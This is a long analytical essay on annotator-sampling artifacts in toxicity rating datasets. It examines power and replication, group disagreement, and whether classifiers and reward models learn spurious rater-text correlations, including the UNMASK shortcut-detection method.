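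Maurer and colleagues take the effects that failed to reappear as a sign of variation within groups. That may be right, but a real effect can also fail to survive because half the annotators provide too little evidence. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the *power* of a test. Suppose every effect is real and has the same power $p$ in each half. An effect survives in both halves with probability $p^2$, and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. Of the effects that survive anywhere, the share that survive in both is therefore

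$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

If $p$ is two thirds, this share is one half. So we would see the D3CODE result if every surviving effect were real and each half had a two in three chance of detecting it.

That level of power is realistic. A real effect that is three standard errors from zero in the full dataset would be only about 2.1 standard errors from zero with half the annotators, because the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large. An ordinary 90% interval would then exclude zero about 68% of the time, and the horseshoe prior would lower that rate further.

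The same overlap could also arise if half of the surviving effects were real and always detected, while the rest were flukes. Comparing the estimates from the two halves would be more informative. Suppose an interaction is 0.20 in one half and 0.12 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the larger estimate survives, but the two differ by 0.08 with a standard error of 0.14, so they are consistent. Maurer and colleagues avoid comparing coefficients in this experiment because some of the characteristics have different scales. That is a good reason not to compare the coefficient for care with the one for age, but the Egyptian interaction has the same units in both halves.

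Effects that appeared in both halves are hard to attribute to a chance selection of annotators. If a nonexistent effect had a 1% chance of appearing in each half, we would expect about eight false effects in each half among the 816 in each regression, but only 0.08 that appeared in both.

However, a split like this can't detect every artifact. Both halves rated the same texts, so an item-sampling artifact would appear in both. Both halves were also recruited in the same way, so if a country's annotators had all come from one university, each half would be a sample of that university's students.

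### New annotators and new items together

A tougher test changes the texts as well as the annotators. Maurer and colleagues approximated this with CTDP, whose batches they had rebuilt from the lists of annotators. They drew three subsets of 300 batches each, together about 16% of the dataset, and fitted a regression to each. The subsets had different comments and annotators but the same instructions.

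No linguistic feature survived in two or more subsets, either alone or in an interaction with an annotator characteristic. The only single characteristics that survived in all three were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought the site should remove it. Six interactions survived in at least two subsets, all between two annotator characteristics. One was between annotators' own experience of toxic comments and their view of technology's impact on society.

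This result is weak evidence against annotator-item interactions. The regressions failed to find a repeatable effect even for slurs and insults, and everyone accepts that slurs affect toxicity ratings.

One likely reason is low power. Each subset contains about 5% of the data, which makes standard errors roughly 4.3 times as large as in the full dataset. An effect five standard errors from zero in the full data would be only about 1.2 from zero in a subset, and an ordinary 90% interval would exclude zero about 31% of the time. The chance of surviving in at least two of three subsets is

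$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3,$$

or about 23% when $p = 0.31$. Even a very clear effect would therefore usually fail this test. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that some effects might have survived in the full data.

The choice of predictors is probably another reason. People who want a site to remove a comment usually want it removed because of its slurs. Once the regression includes whether an annotator wants the comment removed, the slurs explain little more. The same applies to a group's reaction to slurs, because that reaction also influences whether its members want the comment removed. Leaving these two questions out of the regression would be a fairer test of how much the text explains.

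The two questions predicted toxicity ratings in every subset, which is also unsurprising, since someone who has just called a comment toxic is likely to want it removed. The relationship is stable, but the questions nearly repeat the toxicity question, so it shows little about who disagrees about what.

If an effect disappears when both the annotators and the items are new, we can't tell which change removed it. A researcher with money for new ratings should therefore change one at a time. Having new annotators rate the old items tests for an annotator-sampling artifact, and having the original annotators rate new items tests for an item-sampling artifact.

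### Groups that rated the same comments

If every group rates every comment, differences between the groups' ratings can't come from their having rated different comments. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) built such a dataset for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, using three pools of raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news comments, 382,500 ratings in total.

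The differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The African American and control pools did not differ significantly on toxicity, but the control pool's odds of calling a comment a threat were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. The direction also varied, since the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to call a comment an insult.

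Goyal and colleagues describe most of these differences as statistically significant, but their test probably overstates the evidence. They included rater identifiers as a covariate, but the test of the whole model has only three degrees of freedom, so the model can't have given each rater a separate baseline. The LGBTQ difference in toxicity is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. If adding rater baselines enlarged the standard errors as much as it did in POPQUORN, the difference would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The standard errors could grow even more here, because a few hundred raters supplied all the ratings, averaging several hundred each.

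A small average difference can hide large disagreements in both directions. Goyal and colleagues found that the average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments. But each average came from only five ratings. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two pools with identical views would differ by that much about 11% of the time. A second control pool would have shown how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

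Of the comments with these large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with equal pool averages. This fits the idea that identity matters most when people discuss it. But two thirds of the whole sample was chosen for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly more than we would expect from a random selection.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) also balanced its raters. Each of its 6,822 posts had six ratings, three from members of the group the post was about and three from outsiders. The two sets of raters reached different labels on 27.5% of posts. Again, some of this must be chance. If each rater had a 25% probability of calling a particular post toxic, two panels of three would reach opposite majorities about 26% of the time.

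The direction of the differences is more informative. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. The result for posts about Black people is the reverse of the general pattern that Sachdeva and colleagues found in Measuring Hate Speech, where annotators were more sensitive to comments that targeted their own racial group.

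Both results could be real. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*, so annotators outside that group had to guess how its members would feel, and they may have guessed too high. Their posts were also machine-generated, while those in Measuring Hate Speech came from social media. Because of these differences, the study doesn't directly test the original finding, but it does show that "Black annotators are more sensitive to anti-Black text" is too simple a description.

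### How much demographics explain

Two studies of language models measured how often a model's label matched a person's. They are therefore only indirect evidence about whether groups of people disagree, although their results seem to suggest that demographics hardly matter.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, combined 219,359 ratings from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech, including POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech. They asked two models to label the same texts and ran a regression to predict when a model's label would match an annotator's. With only the annotator's gender and ethnicity and the dataset as predictors, the pseudo-$R^2$, a rough measure of how well a model fits, was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added four kinds of information:

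- the item's difficulty, based on how varied its ratings were
- the annotator's sensitivity, based on how their rating ranked among the ratings of that item
- how closely the annotator agreed with others of the same gender and ethnicity
- the rating itself

Alipour and colleagues suggest that difficult items may go unevenly to different groups, which could make a model appear to favour one of them. This is the same problem as an annotator-sampling artifact, but they didn't count who received which items. Their comparison is also rather unfair to demographics, because all four additions come from the ratings that the regression is meant to match, so an annotator's rating will predict agreement better than their gender does.

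The demographic differences also remained. The models matched Black annotators less often than white ones in all five datasets, and this gap grew slightly after the additions. The gap corresponds to a match rate of about 57% instead of 60%. Most other gaps varied across datasets. For example, the models' labels correlated more with women's ratings in four datasets and with men's in the fifth.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* found similar inconsistency with three models and four sets of texts. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness in POPQUORN, but more with non-white annotators about toxicity in another dataset. Within each dataset, the three models generally agreed more with the same groups. This suggests that the differences come from the data, such as who the annotators were or which items they rated, rather than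 from a fixed preference in the models. The differences were small, with probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the human annotators was the best predictor of agreement.

These results are a good reason not to generalise about a group from a single dataset. They don't show that group differences are unreal, because a real difference can explain very little of the total variation. If a tenth of annotators rate a kind of text half a point higher than everyone else, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, group membership explains only about 1.6% of the variance. That figure is low partly because the group is small, and half a point could still matter a lot to the people in the group.

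### A group difference that the outcome can't measure

A 2026 study shows how easily differences in which comments annotators are assigned can get mixed up with disagreement between them. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* analysed 44,813 rows from Measuring Hate Speech, each pairing a comment about people of color with one of its annotators. It represented each comment's meaning with 62 numbers and tested whether meaning predicted the hate speech score differently for white annotators and annotators of color. The interaction was highly significant but explained only about 1.9% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained.

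However, the score from Kennedy and colleagues' model applies to the comment, not to the individual annotator. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *hatespeech 3-class column*, one of the corpus's creators gives the example of a comment whose four annotators gave 40 answers, which were combined into a single score of 0.46.

Suppose two white annotators find a comment harmless and two Black annotators find it vicious. The data contain four rows for this comment, all with the same combined score. If every comment had the same mix of annotators, the estimated interaction would be exactly zero, however strongly the groups disagreed. The study's averages (0.07 for white annotators, against 0.03) show only that white annotators' rows belong to comments with slightly higher combined scores, not that these annotators "assigned slightly higher scores," as the study reports.

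The study does not account for how comments were assigned to annotators, and its main result depends on differences in who rated which comments. Chance alone would rarely produce such a strong result, so it probably has another cause. Annotators' own answers contribute to the score, so some real disagreement can enter it when the mix of raters varies. The selection of rows may also matter, because annotators recorded which groups a comment targeted. If the study kept only the rows where an annotator had named people of color, each group's rows would depend on how that group identified targets. Neither possibility would justify reading the interaction as a difference in how the groups rate hatefulness.

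The study also treats all the rows as independent and has no baselines for annotators or comments, a separate problem acknowledged in the paper. Adding baselines wouldn't fix the outcome, but using different columns would. According to Hugging Face's dataset card, the public file also includes each annotator's own answers to the ten questions. Sachdeva and colleagues modelled those answers and controlled for how hateful each comment was, so their analysis can detect disagreement about the same comment.

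### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher can mistake chance variation among annotators for a group's view, or dismiss a group's real view as chance, and both mistakes can hurt the same people. If a researcher concludes from a few annotators' ratings that Hindus tolerate abusive slang, a platform might give Hindu users less protection. If a minority recognises an insult that other people miss, and a researcher calls its ratings an artifact, the platform will keep missing the insult.

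Making the statistical test stricter makes the first mistake less common but the second more common, especially for small groups. In the earlier example with random slopes, six group members gave a standard error of 0.27 points, so their average reaction would have to be 0.54 points to be two standard errors from zero. With 600 members, a reaction one tenth as strong, about 0.05 points, would be enough.

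I think researchers should be able to leave a flagged effect undecided. A claim about what a religious or ethnic group believes should require strong evidence that the disagreement is real, and deleting the group's ratings should require strong evidence that the effect is an artifact. Without either, a researcher can keep the ratings, make no claim about the group and recruit more of its members to rate the same comments.

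A wrong explanation for an effect doesn't rule out a real difference between groups. It is quite possible that the Hindu effect in Measuring Hate Speech is an artifact and that Hindu readers still react differently from others to some kinds of non-standard text. For example, some of them might understand Hindi words in Latin letters that software labels as X. Data from six or seven people in the United States can't settle whether such a difference exists.

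The table applies the checks to the Hindu case and to the link between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts, the best-supported interaction described here.

| Check | Hindu annotators and non-standard text | Racist beliefs and anti-Black posts |
|---|---|---|
| Do the items suggest a reason for the difference? | Not clearly. The feature mixes slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters, and Maurer and colleagues saw a coincidence | Yes. The posts express the kind of prejudice that the scale measures |
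| How many people are behind it? | Six or seven Hindu annotators (estimate) | 641 people in one study and 173 in the other |
| Did the groups rate comparable items? | Unknown. Most comments had no Hindu rater | Yes. Everyone rated the same 15 posts, and each of the 571 posts had the same mix of raters |
| Did anyone predict it? | No. It was one of 677 effects in a search | Yes. Sap and colleagues based the prediction on earlier psychology |
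| Did it reappear with newly recruited annotators? | Nobody has tried | Yes, though more weakly |
| Did it reappear with new items? | Nobody has tried | Yes, with 113 anti-Black posts |
| **Verdict** | **Probably an artifact.** Keep the ratings, make no claim about Hindus, and have more Hindu and non-Hindu annotators rate the same comments | **Probably a real disagreement among US annotators.** Keep it visible in the data, and decide openly whose judgement the labels should follow |

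## What experiments show about models learning such signals

Maurer and colleagues describe a link between Hindu annotators and non-standard text, and call it "reasonable to assume" that language models may pick up such spurious signals. They did not train a model to check this, and no published experiment seems to have tested it directly. A direct test would involve training a model on toxicity ratings with a known mismatch between raters and items, then measuring whether it learned the false effect. The existing evidence is indirect, and its relevance depends on how the artifact would get into the model.

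### Merged labels and named groups

Most toxicity classifiers train on aggregated labels, with no information about the raters. If lenient raters labeled most of the misspelled comments, the classifier can learn to treat misspelling as a sign of lower toxicity. It might then give a misspelled threat a lower score than the same threat spelled correctly.

An *annotator-conditioned* model predicts a particular rater's rating from the comment and information about that rater. The information can be an identifier, such as "annotator 72", or a description, such as "Hindu woman aged 30". Such a model can learn that a group finds misspelled text harmless, even if only two or three members of the group rated any. If someone then asked it how Hindus react to misspelled insults, its answer would reflect the standards of those two or three people.

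In the Hindu case, merged labels are the smaller worry. Suppose 5% of the comments in the filtered sample are rich in X tokens, which gives about 885 ratings of such comments. Suppose also that Hindu annotators supplied 20 of those ratings and 60 of the other 16,808, and that they call comments hateful 20 percentage points less often than other people do. The apparent effect of X tokens is then

$$\left(\frac{20}{885} - \frac{60}{16{,}808}\right) \times (-0.20) \approx -0.004,$$

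or about −0.4 percentage points. A classifier trained on merged labels could learn very little from that. But for a model told each annotator's religion, those 20 ratings are the *only* examples of Hindu annotators reacting to such text.

The model needs the annotator's religion as an input. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* trained annotator-conditioned models on what appears to be the same corpus, with about four annotators per text. The listed annotator details include race, age and ideology but not religion, so those models couldn't have learned the Hindu link from an explicit religion label.

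### The nearest thing to a direct test

The closest experiment is in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), which studied reward models. These models predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. The people who supply the preferences often write their own prompts, so the people who rate one kind of answer can differ systematically from those who rate another. For example, medical experts may ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon.

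Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with a public dataset whose prompts are either ordinary requests for help or attempts to provoke harmful answers. Each simulated rater cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the reward model was given each rater's goal. The researchers varied how often a rater's goal matched the kind of prompt. At 50%, the goal and the kind of prompt were unrelated. At 100%, raters who cared about helpfulness judged only requests for help, and raters who cared about harmlessness judged only provocations.

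The table shows how often the models predicted the preferred answer after training on 30,000 comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, and each range covers three model designs.

| Matches in training | Accuracy when goal and prompt match | Accuracy when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9–66.3% | 60.0–63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2–68.4% | 55.9–58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1–68.4% | 53.5–54.9% |

With a complete mismatch between raters and prompts, the models did little better than guessing on combinations they hadn't seen. A test on data with the same mismatch would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy on the familiar combinations rose. Including 3,000 comparisons of the unfamiliar kind (the 90% row) recovered only one to five points.

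The experiment supports the idea that a model can confuse a rater's preferences with the kind of text the rater happened to see. But its mismatch is far more extreme than a chance imbalance in a toxicity dataset, and each type of rater supplied half the data. The failure also differs slightly, because at 100% the models had no examples of the missing combinations, while a model trained on the Hindu annotators' ratings would have a few misleading ones.

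### Recognising people from what they wrote

Older evidence comes from datasets whose annotators, all crowd workers, wrote the questions or sentences themselves. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, an early language model, on each of three such datasets. Adding the writer's identifier to the input raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, though one of the three gains was not statistically significant.

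BERT could also recognise the most productive writers from the text alone. For the top five in CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91. (F1 combines how many of a writer's texts the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. A perfect score is 1.)

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by writers left out of its training data. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five held-out groups of writers. The 23-point drop is the least certain, because that group had written only about 44 questions. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for roughly half the groups, by up to 10 points in one dataset and 5 in the other.

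The model might have scored lower on unseen writers' questions because those questions were harder. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the earlier errors came more from unfamiliarity with the writer's habits than from a lack of knowledge.

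Writing a text is very different from rating one. Writers have favourite phrases and their own ways of making a wrong answer look wrong, and a model can connect these with the correct label. A rater leaves no trace in a comment that somebody else posted on social media. In the notation used earlier, random assignment means that

$$P(a \mid x) = P(a),$$

so the text gives no information about who rated it. This equation fails in data with an annotator-sampling artifact, but a model can learn raters' standards from the text only as far as the mismatch allows, and a mismatch due to chance will usually be much weaker than a writer's style.

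Raters' standards can still affect a classifier through the labels. Goyal and colleagues describe earlier work that trained classifiers on ratings from different pools of raters, divided by traits such as gender, age and education, and found significant differences in performance. But those experiments compared whole pools and didn't test what happens when unusual raters label one kind of comment.

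### Descriptions that work as name tags

Experiments with annotator-conditioned models mostly find that demographic descriptions add little once a model is given each annotator's identity. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 toxicity ratings from CTDP, made by 5,002 people. Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate final layer for each annotator. They then added a layer for each demographic group, such as one shared by all women. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups.

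Layers for annotators' real groups were no more useful than layers for shuffled groups. On women's ratings, the model scored 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with shuffled groups, on a version of F1 with a maximum of 100. No difference was significant for any group by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. However, each annotator already had a layer trained on their own ratings, which left little for the group layers to add. A model given only descriptions of the annotators might rely on them more.

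In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on five sets of ratings, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (race, age, gender and education), an annotator identifier, or both.

When the model predicted how annotators from the training data would rate new texts, the annotator descriptions helped somewhat and the identifiers helped much more. Using both was no better than using the identifier alone. For annotators who were not in the training data, neither gave a meaningful improvement over using the text alone.

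Orlikowski and colleagues explain the first result by separating annotators with a unique profile from those with a common one. If only one annotator is a Black man aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, for example, that description identifies him, and the model can use it to learn his personal labeling habits. The gains from descriptions were largest for annotators with unique profiles, while those with common profiles showed no consistent or substantial gain.

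The model seems to have learned little about large groups such as women or white people, so this finding suggests it is unlikely to have learned false patterns about them. But it did learn to associate rare descriptions with individual annotators' habits, which is worrying for small groups. With only six or seven Hindu annotators, religion and one or two other traits would often identify one person. If someone later asked the model about a different Hindu with the same profile, it could give the first person's ratings. The test on new annotators might not reveal this, because people with rare profiles have little effect on an average over everyone.

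Annotator identifiers can also keep a model from learning a false group difference. In the earlier example, two lenient members of a group received most of its feature-rich comments. A model with identifiers needs to learn only each member's own rate. A model told only that a person belongs to the group predicts best by assuming that the group becomes more tolerant when the feature is present, although no member does.

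Identifiers are no use for people outside the training data, though, and a platform usually wants to predict how those people will react.

Results differ in other studies on which annotator information helps. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that *When the Majority is Wrong* found the opposite of their result. In that study, demographics improved predictions, while identifiers made them worse than using the text alone. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on a competition in which teams predicted individual annotators' labels. One team's system improved a lot with examples of a rater's past labels and barely at all with demographics, while another team's improved when it included nationality and ethnicity. A third team found annotator details more useful in datasets with few annotators. This would be expected if the details help by identifying individual annotators, because fewer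 details are needed to identify someone in a small pool.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models did not do significantly worse on annotators who supplied few ratings. Disagreement mattered more. For each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others, the squared error of the models' predictions rose by just over 2% of the scale's squared range, or about 0.3 on a five-point scale.

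However, accurate predictions for familiar annotators could still reflect an artifact. A model that had learned the habits of two lenient group members would predict those two people's ratings very well.

### Prompting a model with a description

Researchers also give general-purpose models a demographic description without training them on any ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate POPQUORN's comments for offensiveness, its emails for politeness and a set of tweets for intimacy. They then tested whether adding a description, such as "woman", brought the distribution of a model's ratings closer to that of women's ratings.

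For base models, which have learned only to continue text, the descriptions improved the match for every group on average. For models further trained to follow instructions, they improved the match for white annotators and men but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators and for women. The match worsened most on offensiveness. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's average rating differed from the overall average and how far the description moved the instruction-following models' ratings.

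| Group and task | Actual difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the descriptions trigger stereotypes. They did not train the models on POPQUORN's ratings, so the way its annotators were assigned is unlikely to have caused the errors. A model may already make a false association about a group before fine-tuning, so finding one afterward is not enough to show that the model learned an artifact during fine-tuning.

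The human ratings in this comparison also have an annotator-sampling problem. Alipour and colleagues put Black annotators at about 13% of POPQUORN's raters, which would be about 33 of the 251 people in this study. If people's baselines have a standard deviation of 0.57 points, as estimated earlier, the human estimate of +0.052 has a standard error of about 0.023. The models overshoot it by 0.028, little more than one standard error, so the evidence that they exaggerate Black annotators' reactions is weak. The result for women is much firmer because the study has about 125 of them, which gives a standard error of about 0.009, and the models overshoot by four times that.

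### How reliable a cue has to be

A separate line of work deliberately puts a false cue into the training data and measures when a model follows it. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They printed "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. Every training answer was correct, so a model could succeed by solving the question or by following the cue. They then moved the high reward to a wrong option to see which the model had learned.

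| Questions | How often the cue was right in training | Model follows it to a wrong answer | Accuracy with no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Always | 97–100% | 72–78% |
| CommonsenseQA | No cue in training | 12–16% | – |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Always | 94.6% | 86.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Half the time | 5.3% | 91.0% |

When Jia and Wu replaced "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp", the models followed the cue just as often. So a model can learn to associate misspellings with harmless text even if it had no such association before.

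The last row is especially relevant to sampling artifacts. With four options, a randomly placed cue would be right a quarter of the time, so one that is right half the time is informative. Yet it barely affected the model's answers. The model answered 9% of questions wrongly without a cue, so it would have chosen a randomly marked wrong option about 3% of the time anyway, and the cue raised that rate by only about two percentage points.

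The models probably ignored the weaker cue because they could answer the questions without it. On mathematics problems, accuracy without the cue was 81–87% when the cue had been right half the time in training, but only 32–41% when it had always been right. The models trained with the cue that was always right seem to have learned it partly instead of the mathematics. Jia and Wu can't say why this didn't happen with CommonsenseQA, because the two experiments also differed in their training and in how they presented the cue.

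A reliable cue can affect models even when it is rare. Jia and Wu found that models trained with the cue in only 1% of examples were less accurate on questions where the cue was misleading than models trained without it. This result is tentative because they used a single random seed and test sets of different sizes.

A printed reward is also much easier to detect than a high share of X tokens. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a cue closer to a surface feature by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive. The model then lost accuracy on reviews with the opposite pattern. But the researchers had made the cue easier to learn by tagging the concepts in each review, whereas a toxicity dataset has no tag that marks a comment as non-standard.

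### Weak signals and rare combinations

Most sampling artifacts are weak compared with the real signals in a comment. Training adjusts a model to reduce its *log loss*, a penalty for giving a low probability to the actual label. Suppose a share $q$ of comments has a feature, the feature changes the rate of "hateful" labels by $d$, and the overall rate is $p$. Knowing about the feature reduces the average loss by roughly

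$$\frac{q(1-q)\,d^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

In the earlier example, a mismatch lowered the rate from 39% to 34%. If 5% of comments have the feature, learning this artifact reduces the loss by about 0.00025. If 10% of comments contain a slur, and a slur raises the rate from 30% to 80%, learning about the slur reduces the loss by about 0.049, roughly 200 times as much.

With 10,000 comments, the artifact would be about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so a model could hardly separate it from noise. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such shortcuts, likewise allows that a model may rely on only some of the spurious features in its data.

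But a model that learns about slurs can still gain from learning the artifact too. With 100,000 comments and the same imbalance, the artifact would be about seven standard errors from zero. If no other property of the text explains the lower labels, a flexible model with enough training should come close to reproducing the five-point gap. The gap would matter most for borderline comments. If a platform removes everything that scores above 50%, a misspelled comment that should score 52% would score 47% and stay up.

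A rare combination of group and feature is a different problem because the artifact may be the model's only direct evidence about that combination. In the Hindu example, the 20 ratings of comments rich in X tokens are about 0.1% of the data, and no other Hindu annotators' ratings of such comments contradict them. The model also has the Hindu annotators' 60 ratings of ordinary text and other people's 865 ratings of comments rich in X tokens. It could combine these and treat the 20 ratings as noise, as a regression with strong shrinkage would, or it could learn them as an exception. Nobody has measured which happens.

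Twenty ratings contribute so little to the total loss that training may leave them largely unlearned. But each of POPQUORN's annotators supplied only about 0.4% of its offensiveness ratings, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that models can learn individuals' habits from about this much data. Their result doesn't show that a model also learns how one person reacts to one feature, which would require much more detail from the same few ratings. The models in all these experiments are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

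I think a classifier trained on merged labels from Measuring Hate Speech is unlikely to have learned much from the dataset's Hindu annotators. A model given each annotator's religion could plausibly have learned the false link. An ordinary test on held-out comments might well give it a higher score for doing so, because the Hindu annotators in the test data would be the same six or seven people as in the training data.

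## Testing whether a particular model relies on the feature

To test whether a model has learned a false link, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes. Comparing the model's average scores for misspelled and correctly spelled comments isn't enough, because the two sets of comments differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward model scoring a dataset in which the negative texts also contain more typos. A model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will give the negative texts lower scores, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it responds to sentiment.

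A correlation in the training data is even weaker evidence, because the model may not have learned it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) is a procedure for finding which of a dataset's correlations a text classifier relies on.

### How UNMASK works

Ravuru and Srivastava tested the procedure mainly on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In their dataset, words such as "never" and "not" in the second sentence go with the label "contradiction", although a sentence can contain "never" without contradicting anything. The procedure has five steps:

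1. State the feature as a rule that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains *never*, *no* or *not*". A language model, GPT-4o, proposes the rules after reading 5,000 training examples without their labels.
2. Test whether the rule goes with a label, using Fisher's exact test on 70% of the examples and again on the other 30%. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the rule is true as when it is false (an *odds ratio* of 1.5).
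3. Screen for over-prediction. Take the examples where the rule is true but the label contradicts it, such as sentences with "never" that are not contradictions. If the model predicts "contradiction" for these more often than for examples without the feature, the rule stays in.
4. Edit the feature out while keeping the meaning. GPT-4o rewrites the text, a program checks that the rule is now false, and a second language model judges the label without knowing what it should be.
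5. Measure how much the edit changes the probability that the classifier gives to the suspect label $y$:

$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j).$$

The classifier counts as relying on the feature if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. The procedure compares each text with its own edited version, so differences between texts can't cause the drop.

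### What it found

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to BERT and to RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design.

| Task | Features tested | BERT relies on | RoBERTa relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Toxicity (CivilComments), several features edited together | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Toxicity (CivilComments), one feature edited at a time | 10 | 9 | – |
| Sentiment of film reviews, two datasets | 13 | 0 | – |

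The best evidence that a model can ignore a correlation comes from three language inference features that BERT relied on and RoBERTa didn't. Both models were trained on the same data and tested on the same edited pairs. BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points, while RoBERTa's changed by less than 3 points.

Sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10 for contradiction, yet neither model passed the test for relying on this feature. This is weak evidence that the models ignore it, because the test had only 27 pairs and low power. Ravuru and Srivastava put the power at 0.34, but that figure fits a threshold of 0.05. At the 0.01 threshold they used, it would be about 0.15. The average fall was also 7.4 points, more than for two of the features that BERT did use, so the models may well rely on this one too.

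On CivilComments, a set of online comments, six of the ten rules contained words for identities, such as "Muslim" or "black". When several rules were true of a comment, GPT-4o removed all those features together, so the effect measured for each feature could include the effects of the others. With one feature removed at a time, BERT still relied on nine of them, all except interjections.

Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" caused the largest fall in the probability of "toxic", 67 points for BERT. Insults are good evidence of toxicity, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on them. Removing one may also make a comment less toxic, in which case the score should fall. A human reviewer found that the correct label stayed the same in 94 of 100 edits, but the sample included only five edits per feature.

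In the sentiment test, the rules were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and removing these words hardly changed BERT's predictions. One explanation is that an edited review had to stay negative, so other negative wording replaced "terrible" and BERT recognised that too. This is simpler than Ravuru and Srivastava's reason for expecting the result, which was that such words express what the task measures. Their reason also doesn't explain why removing insults, which express toxicity in the same way, had the largest effect of all. The sentiment result is also uncertain because the test used only one training run.

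The confirmed rules can help repair a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's final layer, using comments chosen so that each rule was true equally often for toxic and non-toxic ones. They measured accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. Accuracy on the worst of these 16 groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1% on the worst group.

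For each of the eight identities, a classifier repaired with a different method made fewer mistakes on harmless comments than one repaired with a list of single words, but it missed more of the toxic comments. Balancing the data this way can weaken a real correlation as easily as a false one.

Ravuru and Srivastava state two main limits of the procedure. It can't find a feature that no simple rule describes, such as a topic or a writing style, and an edit can't hold everything else in the text fixed, which matters a great deal for spelling.

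### Adapting the test to spelling

Two of UNMASK's steps work badly for annotator-sampling artifacts. In the earlier example, a mismatch lowered the share of "hateful" labels from 39% to 34%. The odds ratio for "not hateful" is then

$$\frac{0.66/0.34}{0.61/0.39} = 1.24,$$

so UNMASK would discard the feature before testing the model. The screen for over-prediction also treats the dataset's labels as correct, although they are what is in doubt. If lenient raters called a misspelled threat harmless, a model that does the same will count as right. It is therefore safer to go straight to the edit test.

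For a classifier that sees only text, a researcher can take misspelled comments from outside the training data, correct the spelling (changing "ur dead lol" to "you're dead lol", for example) and compare the scores of the two versions. A few dozen pairs are unlikely to be enough. In the test with 27 pairs, the changes in probability had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. With that much variation, a researcher would need roughly 250 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average change of five points at the 0.01 significance threshold.

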